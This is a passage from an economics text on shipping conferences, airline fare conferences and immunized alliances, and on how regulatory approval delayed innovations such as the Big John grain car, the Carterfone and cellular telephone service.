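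Clyde and Reitzes followed conference rates for 155 combinations of commodity and route from 1985 to 1988. On the two routes where members could sign their own contracts in 1985, both from the United States to Japan, ordinary rates were lower than the other data predicted by about $590 per container, which was 19 percent of the average rate. Conferences did not charge significantly more when outsiders joined and their market share rose.

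Two routes in one year are weak evidence, since something else about trade with Japan in 1985 could have lowered the rates. But customers and lines wanted the contracts. In one of these conferences, the share of members' cargo that moved under contract fell from 40 percent in 1985 and 1986 to 1 percent in 1988, after the conference had taken back the right to sign contracts.

The Ocean Shipping Reform Act of 1998 permanently gave every line the right, from May 1999, to sign confidential contracts with customers without interference from its conference. The act grew out of a 1995 industry accord in which customers were represented by their own organizations. Stigler expected customers to do best under that condition. Other customers lost the right to the same terms, and the lines kept their antitrust immunity.

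Secrecy mattered because, as on the trucking route, a rate cut is profitable only if rivals don't match it at once. When rates were filed publicly, shipping lines could expect rivals to match any cut. Once they could cut rates privately, the agreement was still legal but no longer worth much to them.

The Federal Maritime Commission (2001), in *The Impact of the Ocean Shipping Reform Act of 1998*, counted 35 conferences in 1998 and 19 by June 2001. At that point, shipping lines reported moving at least 80 percent of their cargo under service contracts. The main transatlantic conference had almost 600 conference-wide contracts in 1998 and three in 2000. Its membership eventually fell from 17 lines to seven.

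Lines turned instead to discussion agreements, in which they discuss the market and adopt rate guidelines that no member has to follow. The FMC checked contracts from 2000 and 2001 and found that lines' success in getting the guideline rates generally depended on market conditions.

### How much conferences had raised rates

Conferences had probably been far more effective in the 1970s. Otani estimates in *Industry Dynamics with Cartels* (2024) that they kept rates $1,807 per container above marginal cost from 1973 to 1979, and $998 above it from 1980 to 1983. These margins were roughly 30 to 70 percent of average rates, depending on the route and period. Former shipping executives told Matsuda and Otani, for *Unified Container Shipping Industry Data From 1966* (2022), that carriers outside the conferences charged 20 to 30 percent less than members on the same routes.

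Rates fell sharply around 1980, when Sea-Land, the biggest conference member, began leaving conferences to set its own rates. Matsuda and Otani find a break in rates on all six major routes by that year. Sea-Land's withdrawals concerned trade between America and Asia, but rates changed first on routes that did not touch the United States. The reopening of the Suez Canal had also increased the supply of shipping between Asia and Europe. Conferences weakened everywhere at about the same time, so Otani has no unaffected route for comparison. The estimates therefore depend on how well the model separates the conferences' influence from changes in cost and demand.

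Shipping lines spent much of the rent from high rates on ships. The rates encouraged lines to enter the business and build larger vessels, much as high air fares had paid for half-empty planes. In Otani's model, removing the conferences from 1973 to 1983 would have left the combined gains of customers and lines almost unchanged before subtracting what the lines spent on entry and fleets. After subtracting that spending, society would have been 2.7 percent better off on the transpacific routes and 4.4 percent better off between Asia and Europe. The calculation ends in 1983, so it omits any benefit from the ships' later use, which would count in the conferences' favor.

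### The argument that competition would be destructive

Defenders of conferences argue that scheduled shipping can't sustain ordinary competition, because a ship costs almost as much to sail half empty as full. Suppose two ships serve a port with 1,500 containers to send. Each ship can hold 1,000 containers, and each voyage costs $1 million plus $200 for every container carried. If the ships split the cargo evenly, both cover their costs at about $1,533 a container.

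Either line could do better by charging $1,400 and filling its ship. The other would then have only 500 containers and a heavy loss, so it would have to cut its price, and both would have reason to keep undercutting each other until the price neared $200. Eventually one line withdraws its ship. The remaining ship can't carry all the cargo, so the price rises sharply and a second ship returns. Economists call this an empty core, meaning that however the lines and customers divide the business, some group of them could do better by making a separate deal. A conference could, in principle, stop the cycle.

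When European governments granted conferences a block exemption in 1986, they accepted that conferences brought stability. A block exemption protects every agreement that meets its conditions, without individual approval. In 2003 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, began a review that required the lines to prove that conferences caused stable rates and reliable service, and that no less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same results.

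Shipping lines could not show that they needed their European antitrust exemption to keep rates stable. The European Commission found that rates were volatile with or without conferences. It attributed what stability there was to individual contracts and to agreements on sharing ships, neither of which required lines to fix prices together. The exemption ended on October 18, 2008. American law since 1984 had put the burden of proof on the Federal Maritime Commission rather than on the lines, which probably helps to explain why the American immunity survived on similarly weak evidence.

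The repeal let the Federal Maritime Commission's *Study of the 2008 Repeal of the Liner Conference Exemption* (2012) compare the route from Asia to Europe, where lines could no longer discuss rates, with the route from Asia to the United States, where they still could. The study compares the period before the repeal, from January 2006 to September 2008, with the period after it, from October 2008 to December 2010.

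| | Asia to Europe | Asia to the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in average revenue per container | −$141 | −$150 |
| Typical swing in revenue around its average (standard deviation) | $260 before, $510 after | $90 before, $260 after |
| Share of ship capacity filled | 86.9% before, 85.0% after | 86.1% before, 78.7% after |

Revenue fell by almost the same amount on both routes, so the repeal had no visible effect on the level of rates. Terminal handling charges in Europe mostly rose, although the Commission had hoped they would fall. An earlier Korean study of a shorter period, however, found that revenue on the European route fell significantly compared with revenue on the American one.

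Other factors confound both comparisons. The repeal coincided with a recession that caused the largest fall in trade in the history of liner shipping. Many of the same lines served both routes, so cheaper service on one could have affected the other. By 2008, confidential contracts had already left European conferences with little power over rates, so the comparisons are poor evidence of what a strong conference could do. They do suggest that the immunity had become nearly useless to the lines for raising prices.

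Defenders of the agreements can point to the larger swings in European rates. The South Korean line Hanjin told the FMC that this volatility and the end of the conference had contributed to its huge losses. Hanjin collapsed in 2016, even though discussion agreements were still legal on its transpacific routes. Rates on the American route were also steadier partly because more of its cargo moved under annual contracts, which customers can sign without any agreement among lines.

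Sagers (2006), in *The Demise of Regulation in Ocean Shipping*, treats the years after 1998 as a natural experiment on the old theory that scheduled shipping depended on conferences controlling prices. The conferences lost control of prices, but scheduled shipping continued. Otani's results raise a further problem for the defence of conferences, because if conference profits drew more ships into the industry, conferences were adding to the excess capacity they were supposed to manage.

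### Sharing ships without sharing prices

As conferences declined, lines increasingly shared ships. A weekly service on an eight-week round trip needs eight ships. A line with four can sail only every two weeks, but two such lines can offer weekly sailings by giving each other space on their ships. Groups that do this on many routes are called alliances. The lines' trade association, the World Shipping Council, stresses that each member still markets and prices its space separately. According to industry reports that the FMC cited in 2001, alliances and new technology cut average costs by more than $260 per container in four years.

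But lines that run ships together also have to agree on how many to run. A joint limit on sailings, like a cap on truck loads, can raise rates even if each line sets its own price. Lines can impose such a limit by agreeing to cancel scheduled sailings, which are then called blank sailings.

This possibility became a political dispute during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2022 President Biden accused the lines of raising prices by as much as 1,000 percent. In May the FMC concluded from its investigation that consumer demand had overwhelmed the supply of ships and that port congestion had worsened the shortage. The European Commission's *Expiry of Commission Regulation (EC) No 906/2009* (2023) also describes a temporary excess of demand, with record profits for the lines. When customers need space at almost any price and nobody can add ships quickly, rates can rise steeply without collusion.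 Alliances may still have contributed indirectly by discouraging new lines from entering, which makes a shortage last longer. Customers told the Commission that ship-sharing groups now seemed to help make entry prohibitively expensive.

The same review concerned a separate European exemption for consortia, the EU's term for ship-sharing groups. The exemption was supposed to help smaller lines, but the few consortia that qualified for it in 2020 each included one of the five largest. No line named it as a reason for joining a consortium. The Commission let it expire on April 25, 2024. Lines can still share ships in Europe, but they must now comply with general competition law.

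Congress kept the American antitrust immunity. The Congressional Research Service had suggested in 2008 that lawmakers might reconsider it, since the American liner fleet in foreign trade had almost disappeared. The Ocean Shipping Reform Act of 2022 instead strengthened customers' protection against unfair fees and refusals to carry their goods. A 2024 rule on refusing space now requires shipping lines to send the FMC a yearly export policy, according to MarineLink's *FMC Advisory* (2026).

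Customers have also won cases under the older parts of the law. MarineLink's *FMC Decision Upheld That Detention Fees During Port Closure Are Unfair* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the FMC's decision against Evergreen, which had charged a trucker for returning a container late while the port was closed. Such remedies help customers with a specific grievance, but they don't lower rates that are high because ships are scarce.

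The FMC relies heavily on what the lines file to watch for joint restrictions on capacity. Properly filed agreements receive limited antitrust immunity, and some lines must also report blank and delayed sailings. On December 2, 2026, the FMC ordered the lines MSC and ZIM to explain why it should not penalize them over an agreement they had not filed. gCaptain's *FMC Launches Enforcement Action Against MSC and ZIM Over Undisclosed Shipping Agreement* (2026) reports that the lines had filed a cooperation agreement in November 2024 and described their cooperation as informal and mostly limited to exchanging space.

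But two months before that filing, they had signed a much broader master agreement that set detailed terms for blank sailings and port rotations and apparently allowed them to reduce capacity. The FMC learned of the master agreement only in September 2026, two years after the lines signed it. It also alleges that they submitted late and inaccurate reports on cancelled sailings, some with backdated filing dates. The lines have until February 2, 2027, to respond, and the FMC has not yet decided whether they broke the law.

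## International airlines: fare conferences and immunized alliances

Airlines flying between countries once fixed fares in conferences, much as shipping lines did, but they were better protected from new competitors. While a new shipping line could enter any American route, a new airline could fly only where its government had a treaty with the country at the other end, and treaties often limited how many airlines could serve a route.

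### Fares by unanimous vote

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), founded in 1945, is the trade association of the scheduled airlines. Its members agreed on fares by unanimous vote at conferences, and governments then approved the results. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which also controlled fares within the United States, gave the conferences antitrust immunity in 1946. In a treaty that year, the US accepted government control of fares, and Britain agreed not to limit in advance how much capacity airlines offered. American treaties with more than sixty countries followed this pattern.

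Under the unanimity rule, an airline with low costs could cut a fare only if the airline with the highest costs agreed. Governments were a weak check because many owned one of the airlines. The conferences also set service standards, so members had less room than American domestic airlines to spend their rents competing for passengers.

Charter airlines stayed outside the conferences and sold cheap group travel across the Atlantic. In September 1977, the British entrepreneur Freddie Laker started Skytrain, a low-fare service from London to New York. Airways reports that it made £2 million in its first year but collapsed in February 1982 with debts of £270 million. Laker sued 12 IATA airlines, alleging that they had conspired to destroy the company with predatory fares, much as shipping conferences had once used fighting ships against rivals. The airlines settled in 1985 before any trial,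 and a company with such debts could have failed without a conspiracy.

In 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered IATA to show why its fare conferences should keep their approval. Foreign governments protested. By IATA's own account, the outcome mainly affected North Atlantic passenger fares, which came under special rules agreed between governments.

By 1985 the Department of Transportation was responsible for the decision. It found that the conferences substantially reduced competition, but it immunized them indefinitely for the sake of foreign relations and told IATA to reapply in five years. The department opened its review of the immunity in 1990 and had still not decided in May 2003, when the Department of Justice urged it to start again.

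What prompted the complaint was a new formula for air freight. Airlines charged for light, bulky goods by volume, counting every 6,000 cubic centimetres as a kilogram, and IATA's members had agreed to change the figure to 5,000. A 60,000-cubic-centimetre box of flowers would then pay for 12 kilograms instead of 10, an increase of 20 percent. The airlines said the new figure better matched how planes filled up. As the Department of Justice pointed out, that didn't explain why they had to adopt it together. (In the same years many cargo airlines were also fixing surcharges in secret, without any immunity.)

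By then a newer form of immunity was weakening the conferences. The Department of Transportation had begun to immunize alliances between airlines, on condition that the partners stopped discussing fares for travel between their home countries at IATA conferences. When officials were considering this condition, an IATA official told FlightGlobal that airlines would have little incentive to attend "if half the competition doesn't show up".

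The Department of Transportation's *DOT Proposes Revoking IATA's Antitrust Exemption* (2006) concluded that airlines could arrange trips on several carriers without the conferences, and that alliances had made this even easier. European authorities had already ended joint cargo rates within Europe in 2001 and had tentatively decided to end or reduce the remaining exemption. American immunity for conferences on fares to Europe and Australia ended on June 30, 2007 (Federal Register, *International Air Transport Association Tariff Conference Proceeding*, 2007), 29 years after the board's challenge.

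### Two legs of one trip

The first immunized alliance, between Northwest and the Dutch airline KLM, dates from 1993. American and European ownership rules prevent airlines from merging across the Atlantic, so an alliance is the closest they can come. Delta, for example, flies from Atlanta to Paris but not on to Toulouse. Its alliance lets it sell the whole trip, with Air France flying the second leg.

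Joint pricing can make such a trip cheaper. Suppose airline 1 sells the flight to Paris for *p*₁ and airline 2 sells the onward flight for *p*₂. Nobody wants one flight without the other, flying costs nothing, and the number of passengers is

*Q* = 120 − *p*₁ − *p*₂.

If the airlines price separately, airline 1 chooses *p*₁ to maximize *p*₁(120 − *p*₁ − *p*₂), which gives *p*₁ = (120 − *p*₂)/2. Airline 2 does the same, so each charges $40. The trip costs $80, 40 people fly, and each airline earns $1,600.

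Airline 1 has no reason to charge less, because at $39 it would attract one more passenger but earn $1,599 instead of $1,600. But airline 2 would earn $40 more from the extra passenger, which airline 1 ignores when it sets its price. If the two choose a single fare together, they take this into account and charge $60. Then 60 people fly, and the airlines earn $3,600 between them instead of $3,200. Economists call this problem of two separate markups double marginalization. It also arises when two railroads carry one shipment.

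Now suppose both airlines fly the whole trip and passengers don't care which one they take. The number of passengers is 120 minus the fare. Each airline decides how many seats to offer, and the fare adjusts to fill them. If one offers 40, the other does best by offering 40 too, so the fare is $40 and the airlines together earn $3,200. If they decide jointly, they again charge $60, carry 60 people and earn $3,600.

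The airlines gain $400 in both cases, although passengers save $20 in the first and pay $20 more in the second. A regulator therefore can't tell from the airlines' eagerness for immunity whether passengers will benefit. Economists call the two legs complements and the two competing flights substitutes. Most large alliances contain both. For example, Delta and Air France sell complements to someone flying from Atlanta to Toulouse, but substitutes to someone flying only from Atlanta to Paris.

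Gillespie and Richard (2011), in *Antitrust Immunity and International Airline Alliances*, point out that partners that don't compete on a trip can set its fare together without immunity. Airlines reply that they need immunity to combine whole networks. American Airlines gave the example of travel from Seattle to London, which British Airways flew nonstop while American's passengers had to change planes in Chicago. American preferred not to sell seats on the nonstop flight because it would lose revenue to British Airways. Under a revenue-sharing venture, American would not mind which plane the passenger took. Gillespie and Richard answer that domestic alliances had sold seats across their combined networks for years without immunity, by agreeing how to treat each other's fares and accepting losses on some routes in exchange for gains on others.

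### What happened to fares

The first estimates were favourable to alliances. *The Price Effects of International Airline Alliances* (Brueckner and Whalen, 2000) found that alliance partners charged about 25 percent less than unallied airlines for trips that combined flights on two airlines. It found no statistically significant fare increase on routes between the partners' hubs, where both might fly. But the data covered only one quarter of 1997, and the study counted any two airlines that sold seats on each other's flights as allies, whether or not they had antitrust immunity.

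Gillespie and Richard, economists at the Department of Justice, tried to isolate the effect of immunity on fares. They examined 1.9 million economy tickets sold from 2005 to 2010 for connecting trips across the Atlantic. Within each of the two alliances that had many immunized members, tickets involving only immunized partners were no cheaper than tickets involving a partner without immunity. They were 0.3 percent more expensive in one alliance and 0.8 percent more expensive in the other, differences that could have been due to chance.

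They also compared nonstop economy fares on 115 transatlantic routes, counting immunized partners as one competitor. Fares were about 7 percent higher on routes with one fewer competitor. A one-way ticket cost $31 more on a route with one competitor than on a similar route with two. The number of airlines seldom changed on any one route, so these comparisons are between different routes, and those with a single competitor may be expensive for other reasons.

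After September 2001, a temporary antitrust exemption let Aloha and Hawaiian Airlines jointly limit seats in Hawaii. This case is a cleaner test because the two competed directly, so their flights were almost pure substitutes. A study by Rene Kamita, cited by Gillespie and Richard, found that fares rose by 35 to 41 percent and stayed high well after the immunity expired.

*Pricing by international airline alliances* (Brueckner and Singer, 2019) covers a longer period, from 1997 to 2016, and uses confidential fares from foreign airlines that earlier researchers lacked. Its estimates agree with Gillespie and Richard's about competing flights but not about connecting ones.

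| | Data | Connecting trips | Nonstop routes where partners compete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brueckner and Whalen | one quarter of 1997 | allies 25% cheaper than unallied airlines | no significant increase |
| Gillespie and Richard | 2005–2010, transatlantic economy | immunity itself made no difference | about 7% dearer for each competitor lost |
| Brueckner and Singer | 1997–2016, worldwide | immunized partners 6.4% cheaper than unallied airlines, other allies 0.7% cheaper | economy fares 4.4% to 9.6% higher from 2010, where partners had immunity |

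The lower figure in the last cell is for partners that also shared revenue. Neither figure differs significantly from the effect of losing a competitor. In another long study, Calzaretta, Eilat and Israel found no such increase, but they assumed the effect was constant from 1998 to 2016. When Brueckner and Singer made a similar assumption in a comparable test, they no longer found an increase either, so their finding depends on treating the years from about 2010 separately. Brueckner and Singer found no clear increase in business class.

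The disagreement about connecting fares is harder to settle. Gillespie and Richard objected that earlier researchers had averaged the fares on each itinerary and given a route with one passenger as much weight as a busy one. That can mislead, but Brueckner and Singer got almost the same result when they weighted by passengers. The foreign fares can't explain much either, because they were only about 2 percent of the connecting data. Gillespie and Richard were also stricter about comparing tickets on the same route at the same time. Neither team was entirely detached. The Department of Transportation, which grants the immunity, commissioned Brueckner and Singer's work, while the Department of Justice had pressed for limits on immunity.

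A great deal depends on who is right. Brueckner and Singer calculated what would happen if the partners on two unnamed routes lost their alliance altogether. Their figures for economy passengers in the third quarter of 2015 were:

| | Route with heavy nonstop traffic | Route with mostly connecting traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonstop passengers would save | $2.06 million | $0.47 million |
| Connecting passengers would pay extra | $3.10 million | $10.81 million |
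| Net cost to passengers | $1.04 million | $10.34 million |

On these figures, immunity is worth having, even on the first route. But if partners can offer the same connecting fares without immunity, as Gillespie and Richard found, ending immunity but keeping the alliance would remove most of the amount in the second row, and passengers on both routes would gain. The evidence that immunity raises fares where partners fly the same route is stronger than the evidence that partners need it to lower fares where each sells part of a trip.

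Fare comparisons also do not account for airlines that never enter the market. By 2009, members of the three big alliances carried over 82 percent of passengers between the US and the European Union. The American Antitrust Institute (2018) worried that immunized alliances at concentrated American hubs would shut out smaller airlines and so raise fares for everyone.

### The price of immunity

The Department of Transportation can approve an agreement that substantially reduces competition only on grounds similar to those the Civil Aeronautics Board adopted in 1952, and only if no alternative that restricts competition less would serve the same purpose. In practice, it has approved most of the large alliances, with conditions.

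The most direct condition is a carve-out, which excludes a route from the immunity. When the department immunized United and Lufthansa in 1996, it carved out Chicago–Frankfurt and Washington–Frankfurt, which both airlines flew. It also carved out several routes at the Department of Justice's request when Continental joined their alliance in 2009, according to Business Travel News' *U S Limits Immunity For Continental Star Carriers On Some EU Routes*.

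A carve-out covers only some of the passengers on a route. On flights from Chicago to Frankfurt, United and Lufthansa had to compete only for passengers who were traveling just between those two cities and had bought their tickets in the United States. They could still agree on fares for passengers who were going on to Vienna or had bought their tickets in Germany. Brueckner and Singer found no sign that carve-outs lowered fares.

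Airlines complained that carve-outs discouraged them from adding flights between their hubs, though United and Lufthansa had increased seats on their two carved-out routes, by 75 percent from Chicago and 105 percent from Washington. The Department of Transportation nevertheless came to share some of the airlines' doubts and stopped requiring carve-outs for partners that pooled revenue. In 2008 it removed the carve-outs on Delta and Air France's routes from Atlanta and Cincinnati to Paris (Department of Transportation, 2025).

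Where airports are full, the Department of Transportation has tried to make room for competitors. At London Heathrow an airline needs slots, which are permissions to take off or land at particular times. In 2010 the department required American and British Airways to give rivals four pairs of slots for ten years, two of them for flights to Boston. Unlike a carve-out, this gives passengers another airline to choose. Brueckner and Singer think new competitors may have offset the harm on New York–London, where several arrived at about the time the two airlines received immunity.

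The largest benefit of immunity may have come through treaties. Under an open-skies treaty, airlines of both countries can fly any route between them, as often as they like. The US offered immunity to foreign airlines partly to persuade their governments to sign, beginning with the Netherlands. Brueckner and Singer estimate that connecting fares were 6.7 percent lower where such a treaty applied. If immunity helped to win the treaties, it may have created more competition than it removed. Once a government has signed, however, the US can use immunity as leverage only by threatening to revoke it.

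### The attempt to end Delta and Aeroméxico's immunity

The department carried out that threat in September 2025. DLA Piper's *Eleventh Circuit vacates DOT order terminating the Delta–Aeroméxico joint venture's approval* (2026) recounts the case. In 2016 the department had approved a venture in which Delta and Aeroméxico would share revenue from flights between the US and Mexico. It examined all 1,687 pairs of cities and expected the number of competitors to fall only in small markets with less than 1 percent of passengers. It worried most about Mexico City's airport, where the partners would hold almost half the slots. It made them give up 24 pairs of slots there and limited the immunity to five years.

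In 2022, the year the airlines applied for renewal, the Mexican government cut capacity at the airport and took slots from US airlines. In 2023 it ordered cargo airlines to leave. The department considered this a breach of the open-skies treaty. It also argued that the partners profited, because they could add flights from Mexico City while others cut back and could carry freight on their passenger flights. Its order would have ended the immunity on January 1, 2026.

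Delta and Aeroméxico sued, and an appeals court suspended the order in November 2025, then struck it down on August 20, 2026. All three judges objected that the department had treated the airlines inconsistently, since it had immunized two American–Japanese ventures at Tokyo's Haneda airport even though the treaty with Japan did not fully open that airport. Two of them also faulted it for looking only at Mexico City, which has 21 percent of flights between the countries, when it had always examined whole networks before. The third judge, Robin Rosenbaum, disagreed because she thought an agency withdrawing an approval could concentrate on the problems it had identified when granting it.

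In *Airline Joint Ventures and the Single Market Rule* (2026), the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains that this wider analysis departs from merger law, under which a merger that harms competition in any one market is illegal, whatever good it does elsewhere. Under that rule, lower fares for people changing planes could not excuse higher fares for people flying nonstop between the partners' hubs.

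The ruling left the immunity in force but did not decide whether the airlines deserve it. Airways reports that the department could seek a rehearing, appeal to the Supreme Court or begin a new review. In 2016 the department limited the immunity to five years, but it has now lasted almost ten because the department extended it while considering the renewal and the court then blocked the department from withdrawing it.

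## Effects on innovation and new firms

Comparisons of fares and freight rates cover only existing services, so they leave out products that supervision delayed and firms that never got started. These losses could be larger than the cost of high prices, but they are harder to measure.

Supervision can slow innovation in several ways. If a firm needs approval before it can offer something new, its rivals may contest the application and profit from every month of delay. On the trucking route, the three firms collect $900 a week in rent. A hearing that kept a cheaper kind of truck off the road for two years would preserve about $94,000 of that rent, so the firms could afford to fight a case they expected to lose. Rules written around existing technology can also prohibit a harmless product that nobody foresaw. And an agency with a duty to protect established firms' revenue may treat a big improvement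 as a harm because it takes customers from those firms.

### The Big John grain car

In 1960 truckers carried most of the grain that the American Southeast bought from the Midwest. The ICC did not control their rates for farm products, and they often hauled grain on the way home from another delivery, sometimes for little more than the cost of fuel. The Southern Railway responded with the Big John, an aluminium hopper car that held more than 100 tons. According to the federal court opinion in *Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pac. Ry. Co. v. United States* (Peck, 1964), Southern proposed to cut its grain rates by an average of 60 percent for customers who shipped at least 450 tons at once, which took five Big Johns or nine ordinary cars.

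The rate cut was due to take effect on August 10, 1961. Barge lines objected, as did flour millers, grain companies such as Cargill, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency with an interest in river traffic. The Department of Agriculture, the southern governors and many grain buyers supported the cut, according to Justice Brennan's 1963 opinion for the Supreme Court in a suit brought by the barge line Arrow.

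The dissent in that case shows why Southern's proposed rate alarmed Arrow. Sending a ton of grain from St. Louis to Birmingham cost $8.70 by rail. Arrow charged $5.48 to take it by barge to Guntersville, Alabama, and then 71 miles by rail. Southern proposed to charge $3.12. The rail leg and the transfer cost Arrow $3.09, so to match Southern it would have had to carry the grain by barge for 3 cents a ton.

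Arrow had a real grievance, since it was paying a railroad $2.20 for those 71 miles while Southern would charge $3.12 for the whole journey. Small buyers who could not unload 450 tons at once could also have been at a disadvantage against larger ones. But a lower charge for the 71 miles would have addressed part of Arrow's complaint without keeping grain expensive for everyone else.

The ICC suspended the new rates for seven months, the longest the law allowed, and Southern voluntarily waited another five. Arrow then sued, and court orders kept the old rates in force until the Supreme Court ruled that only the ICC could suspend a rate. Southern's new rates took effect on May 11, 1963, 21 months late.

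Meanwhile the ICC heard about 150 witnesses, whose testimony filled 15,815 pages. A panel of three commissioners approved the rates in January 1963, but the full commission overruled it in July. The commission found that a minimum charge in Southern's proposal discriminated against ports on the Tennessee River, and that the rates were too low to cover Southern's costs. It estimated those costs by assuming that Southern would use a Big John no more intensively than an old hopper car, although Southern's records showed nearly three times as much use under the new system.

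The commission wanted the new rates to be 16 percent higher, which would still have left them 53 percent below the old ones. So by the end the dispute concerned a small part of the cut, but customers had gone without the entire cut for 21 months. On the St. Louis–Birmingham route, they had paid $5.58 a ton more than Southern wanted to charge.

Congress had given the ICC conflicting instructions. In 1940 it told the agency to preserve transport by rail, road and water, and in 1958 it forbade the agency to keep one carrier's rates up to protect another kind of carrier. Peck's court ruled in May 1964 that the ICC had violated the 1958 instruction, and threw out its order. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Arrow Transportation Co. v. Cincinnati etc. Ry. Co* (1965), set that judgment aside and sent the case back to the ICC to reconsider. Southern eventually won, after four years and 13 appellate hearings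 according to *A Southern legend*, a profile of the railroad's president.

Financial History (2015) reports that by the 1990s Southern was carrying nearly eight million tons of grain a year into the Southeast, ten times as much as in 1960. It links the growth of the region's poultry industry to cheaper grain. Part of its evidence is praise for Southern's president at an award ceremony, and thirty years of growth must have had other causes too.

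The ICC had treated other new services similarly. Judge Hincks describes a case in which two shipping lines protested substantial rate cuts by railroads that carried truck trailers on flatcars between the East and Texas. The ICC ordered the cuts canceled on 66 routes. In both cases the ICC protected one regulated group from another, so this was not capture by a single industry. Southern was an incumbent and could pay for four years of litigation, but a new firm with the same car might well have given up.

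### Outside devices on the telephone network

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, was a regulated monopoly rather than a cartel. Long after chairing the Civil Aeronautics Board, Alfred Kahn called airline regulation "government cartelization, plain and simple", but thought telephone regulation had aimed more directly at protecting customers (quoted in Hausman and Taylor). The telephone cases are therefore better evidence about prior approval than about agreements among rivals.

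The Hush-a-Phone, sold since 1921, was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. AT&T's terms of service, filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), forbade customers to attach anything the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T warned users and shops that the ban covered the Hush-a-Phone, and some distributors stopped selling it.

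Hush-a-Phone Corporation complained to the FCC in December 1948 about a ban on its cup for telephone mouthpieces. The FCC heard final arguments in 1951 and took four more years to decide. It found that the cup did no physical damage to the network, but upheld the ban because the person at the other end heard a quieter, less distinct voice. In *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (Bazelon 1956), the appeals court pointed out that a customer could produce the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that nobody outside the conversation would notice either one. The court also thought it inherently unfair that AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor needed the FCC's permission before selling any.

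AT&T then relaxed its terms slightly, but still banned devices that connected its network to other equipment. One such device was the Carterfone, which the Texas inventor Thomas Carter began selling in 1959. An operator placed a telephone handset in its cradle, and a caller could then talk to someone on a mobile radio. AT&T told customers that they could lose their telephone service for using a Carterfone. Carter sued under antitrust law, but the courts first sent the case to the FCC to decide whether the ban was reasonable.

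AT&T said the ban protected the network. It argued that a company responsible for the whole system had to control every part of it, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC rejected both arguments in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968). The Carterfone had not harmed the network, and AT&T let customers use its own connecting devices. If AT&T improved the network, it could publish new technical standards, and manufacturers would have to meet them or lose their market. AT&T could still bar devices that caused actual harm.

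The FCC's Carterfone rule let AT&T keep harmful devices off its network, as it had reason to want, but took away its power to exclude harmless ones. The FCC could have adopted the same rule years earlier. Bernard Strassburg, an FCC official, admitted in an interview published by History of Computer Communications that the ban on outside devices was basically AT&T's own policy, which regulators had "embraced" for generations. He saw the Carterfone case as a chance to reconsider the ban, which was also making it harder to connect computers by telephone.

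The ruling did not end the dispute. According to complaints that the FCC summarized, AT&T's new terms still banned customers' own signalling units, even harmless ones. Some state regulators also resisted, and in 1974 the FCC had to assert that its rules on connecting equipment overrode theirs.

### The wait for cellular telephones

AT&T's Bell Labs invented cellular telephone service. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, says that the technology was ready in the early 1970s, but American service began only in late 1983. By then customers in Japan and Scandinavia already had it. Hausman blames the FCC for a delay of seven to ten years.

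AT&T wanted one mobile telephone provider in each city, arguing that this would make the best use of scarce frequencies. Its would-be competitors wanted the FCC to exclude AT&T, because mobile telephones might one day compete with AT&T's wired monopoly. The FCC changed its mind more than once before settling on two providers per city in the early 1980s. It gave one licence to the local telephone company and planned to award the other by comparing applicants at hearings. The hearings looked likely to become so complicated that the FCC encouraged applicants to form partnerships instead, and in smaller cities it held lotteries. Hausman thinks the FCC delayed mainly to avoid a hard decision.

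The FCC also held back a product to restrain AT&T. In 1981 AT&T asked to offer voice messaging as part of its local telephone service. The FCC refused, fearing that telephone customers would subsidize the new business, and the court order breaking up AT&T then imposed its own ban. The local companies finally introduced the service in 1990, five to seven years late by Hausman's estimate. Gregory Rosston, an FCC economist who commented on the paper, suggested that the FCC might have withheld permission as a way to press the companies to open their networks to competitors.

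### Estimating the cost of delay

Hausman estimated the value of cellular service from prices and subscriber numbers in the 30 largest American metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993. A 10 percent higher price was associated with about 5 percent fewer subscribers. He then estimated the price at which nobody would subscribe, because people who would have paid more than the actual price gain the difference.

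The simplest calculation assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. In 1996 about 42 million subscribers paid an average of $49 a month. At Hausman's estimate of price sensitivity, demand would reach zero at about $145 a month. Subscribers' gains then range from $96 a month for the keenest to nothing for the least keen, with an average of $48. Across all subscribers that is about $24 billion a year, which is Hausman's lower estimate. He preferred a curved demand line, which gives about $50 billion.

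He then estimated what Americans lost in 1983 by not already having a cellular service that was ten years old. Assuming that the service would have cost 50 percent more than in 1994, he put the loss for that year at $33.5 billion in 1994 dollars, or $16.7 billion if demand had also been half as strong. He put the cost of the whole delay at close to $100 billion.

Estimates like this are large partly because the absence of a product does more harm than a high price. On the trucking route, customers gain $1,800 a week when loads cost $40, and they still gain $450 at the cartel's price of $70. If trucks are kept off the route, customers lose the entire $1,800 and nobody else receives any of it.

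The estimates also depend heavily on prices that nobody has observed. On Hausman's curved demand line, each doubling of the price drives away only about 30 percent of the remaining subscribers, however high the price. Taken literally, this makes the value of cellular service infinite, and Hausman got a finite answer by stopping the calculation at the prices and sales of 1985. In a comment on the paper, the economist Ariel Pakes doubted the method for similar reasons and objected that it left out substitutes such as car phones. He still found the lower estimate believable, because some business customers would surely have paid a great deal.

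Rosston raised a different problem, that cellular service in the 1970s would have differed from the service Americans bought in the 1990s. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so a 50 percent allowance for higher costs may be far too small. An earlier decision might also have given AT&T a monopoly, since the FCC's plans in 1974 and 1975 allowed only one operator. Rosston was defending his own agency, but both objections are sound. They suggest that $100 billion is closer to an upper estimate, though even a much smaller figure would be a large loss from indecision.

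The calculation omits the profits that providers would have earned and, as Pakes pointed out, the inventions that people abandoned because they expected to wait years for approval. Firms that never applied left no record, unlike the airlines that applied to the Civil Aeronautics Board and were turned away. Researchers can sometimes look for the missing product in a place with different rules, such as Japan for cellular service or California for cheap flights. This method works only if the rules in some place allowed firms to offer the product.

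### Jets and Bell Labs

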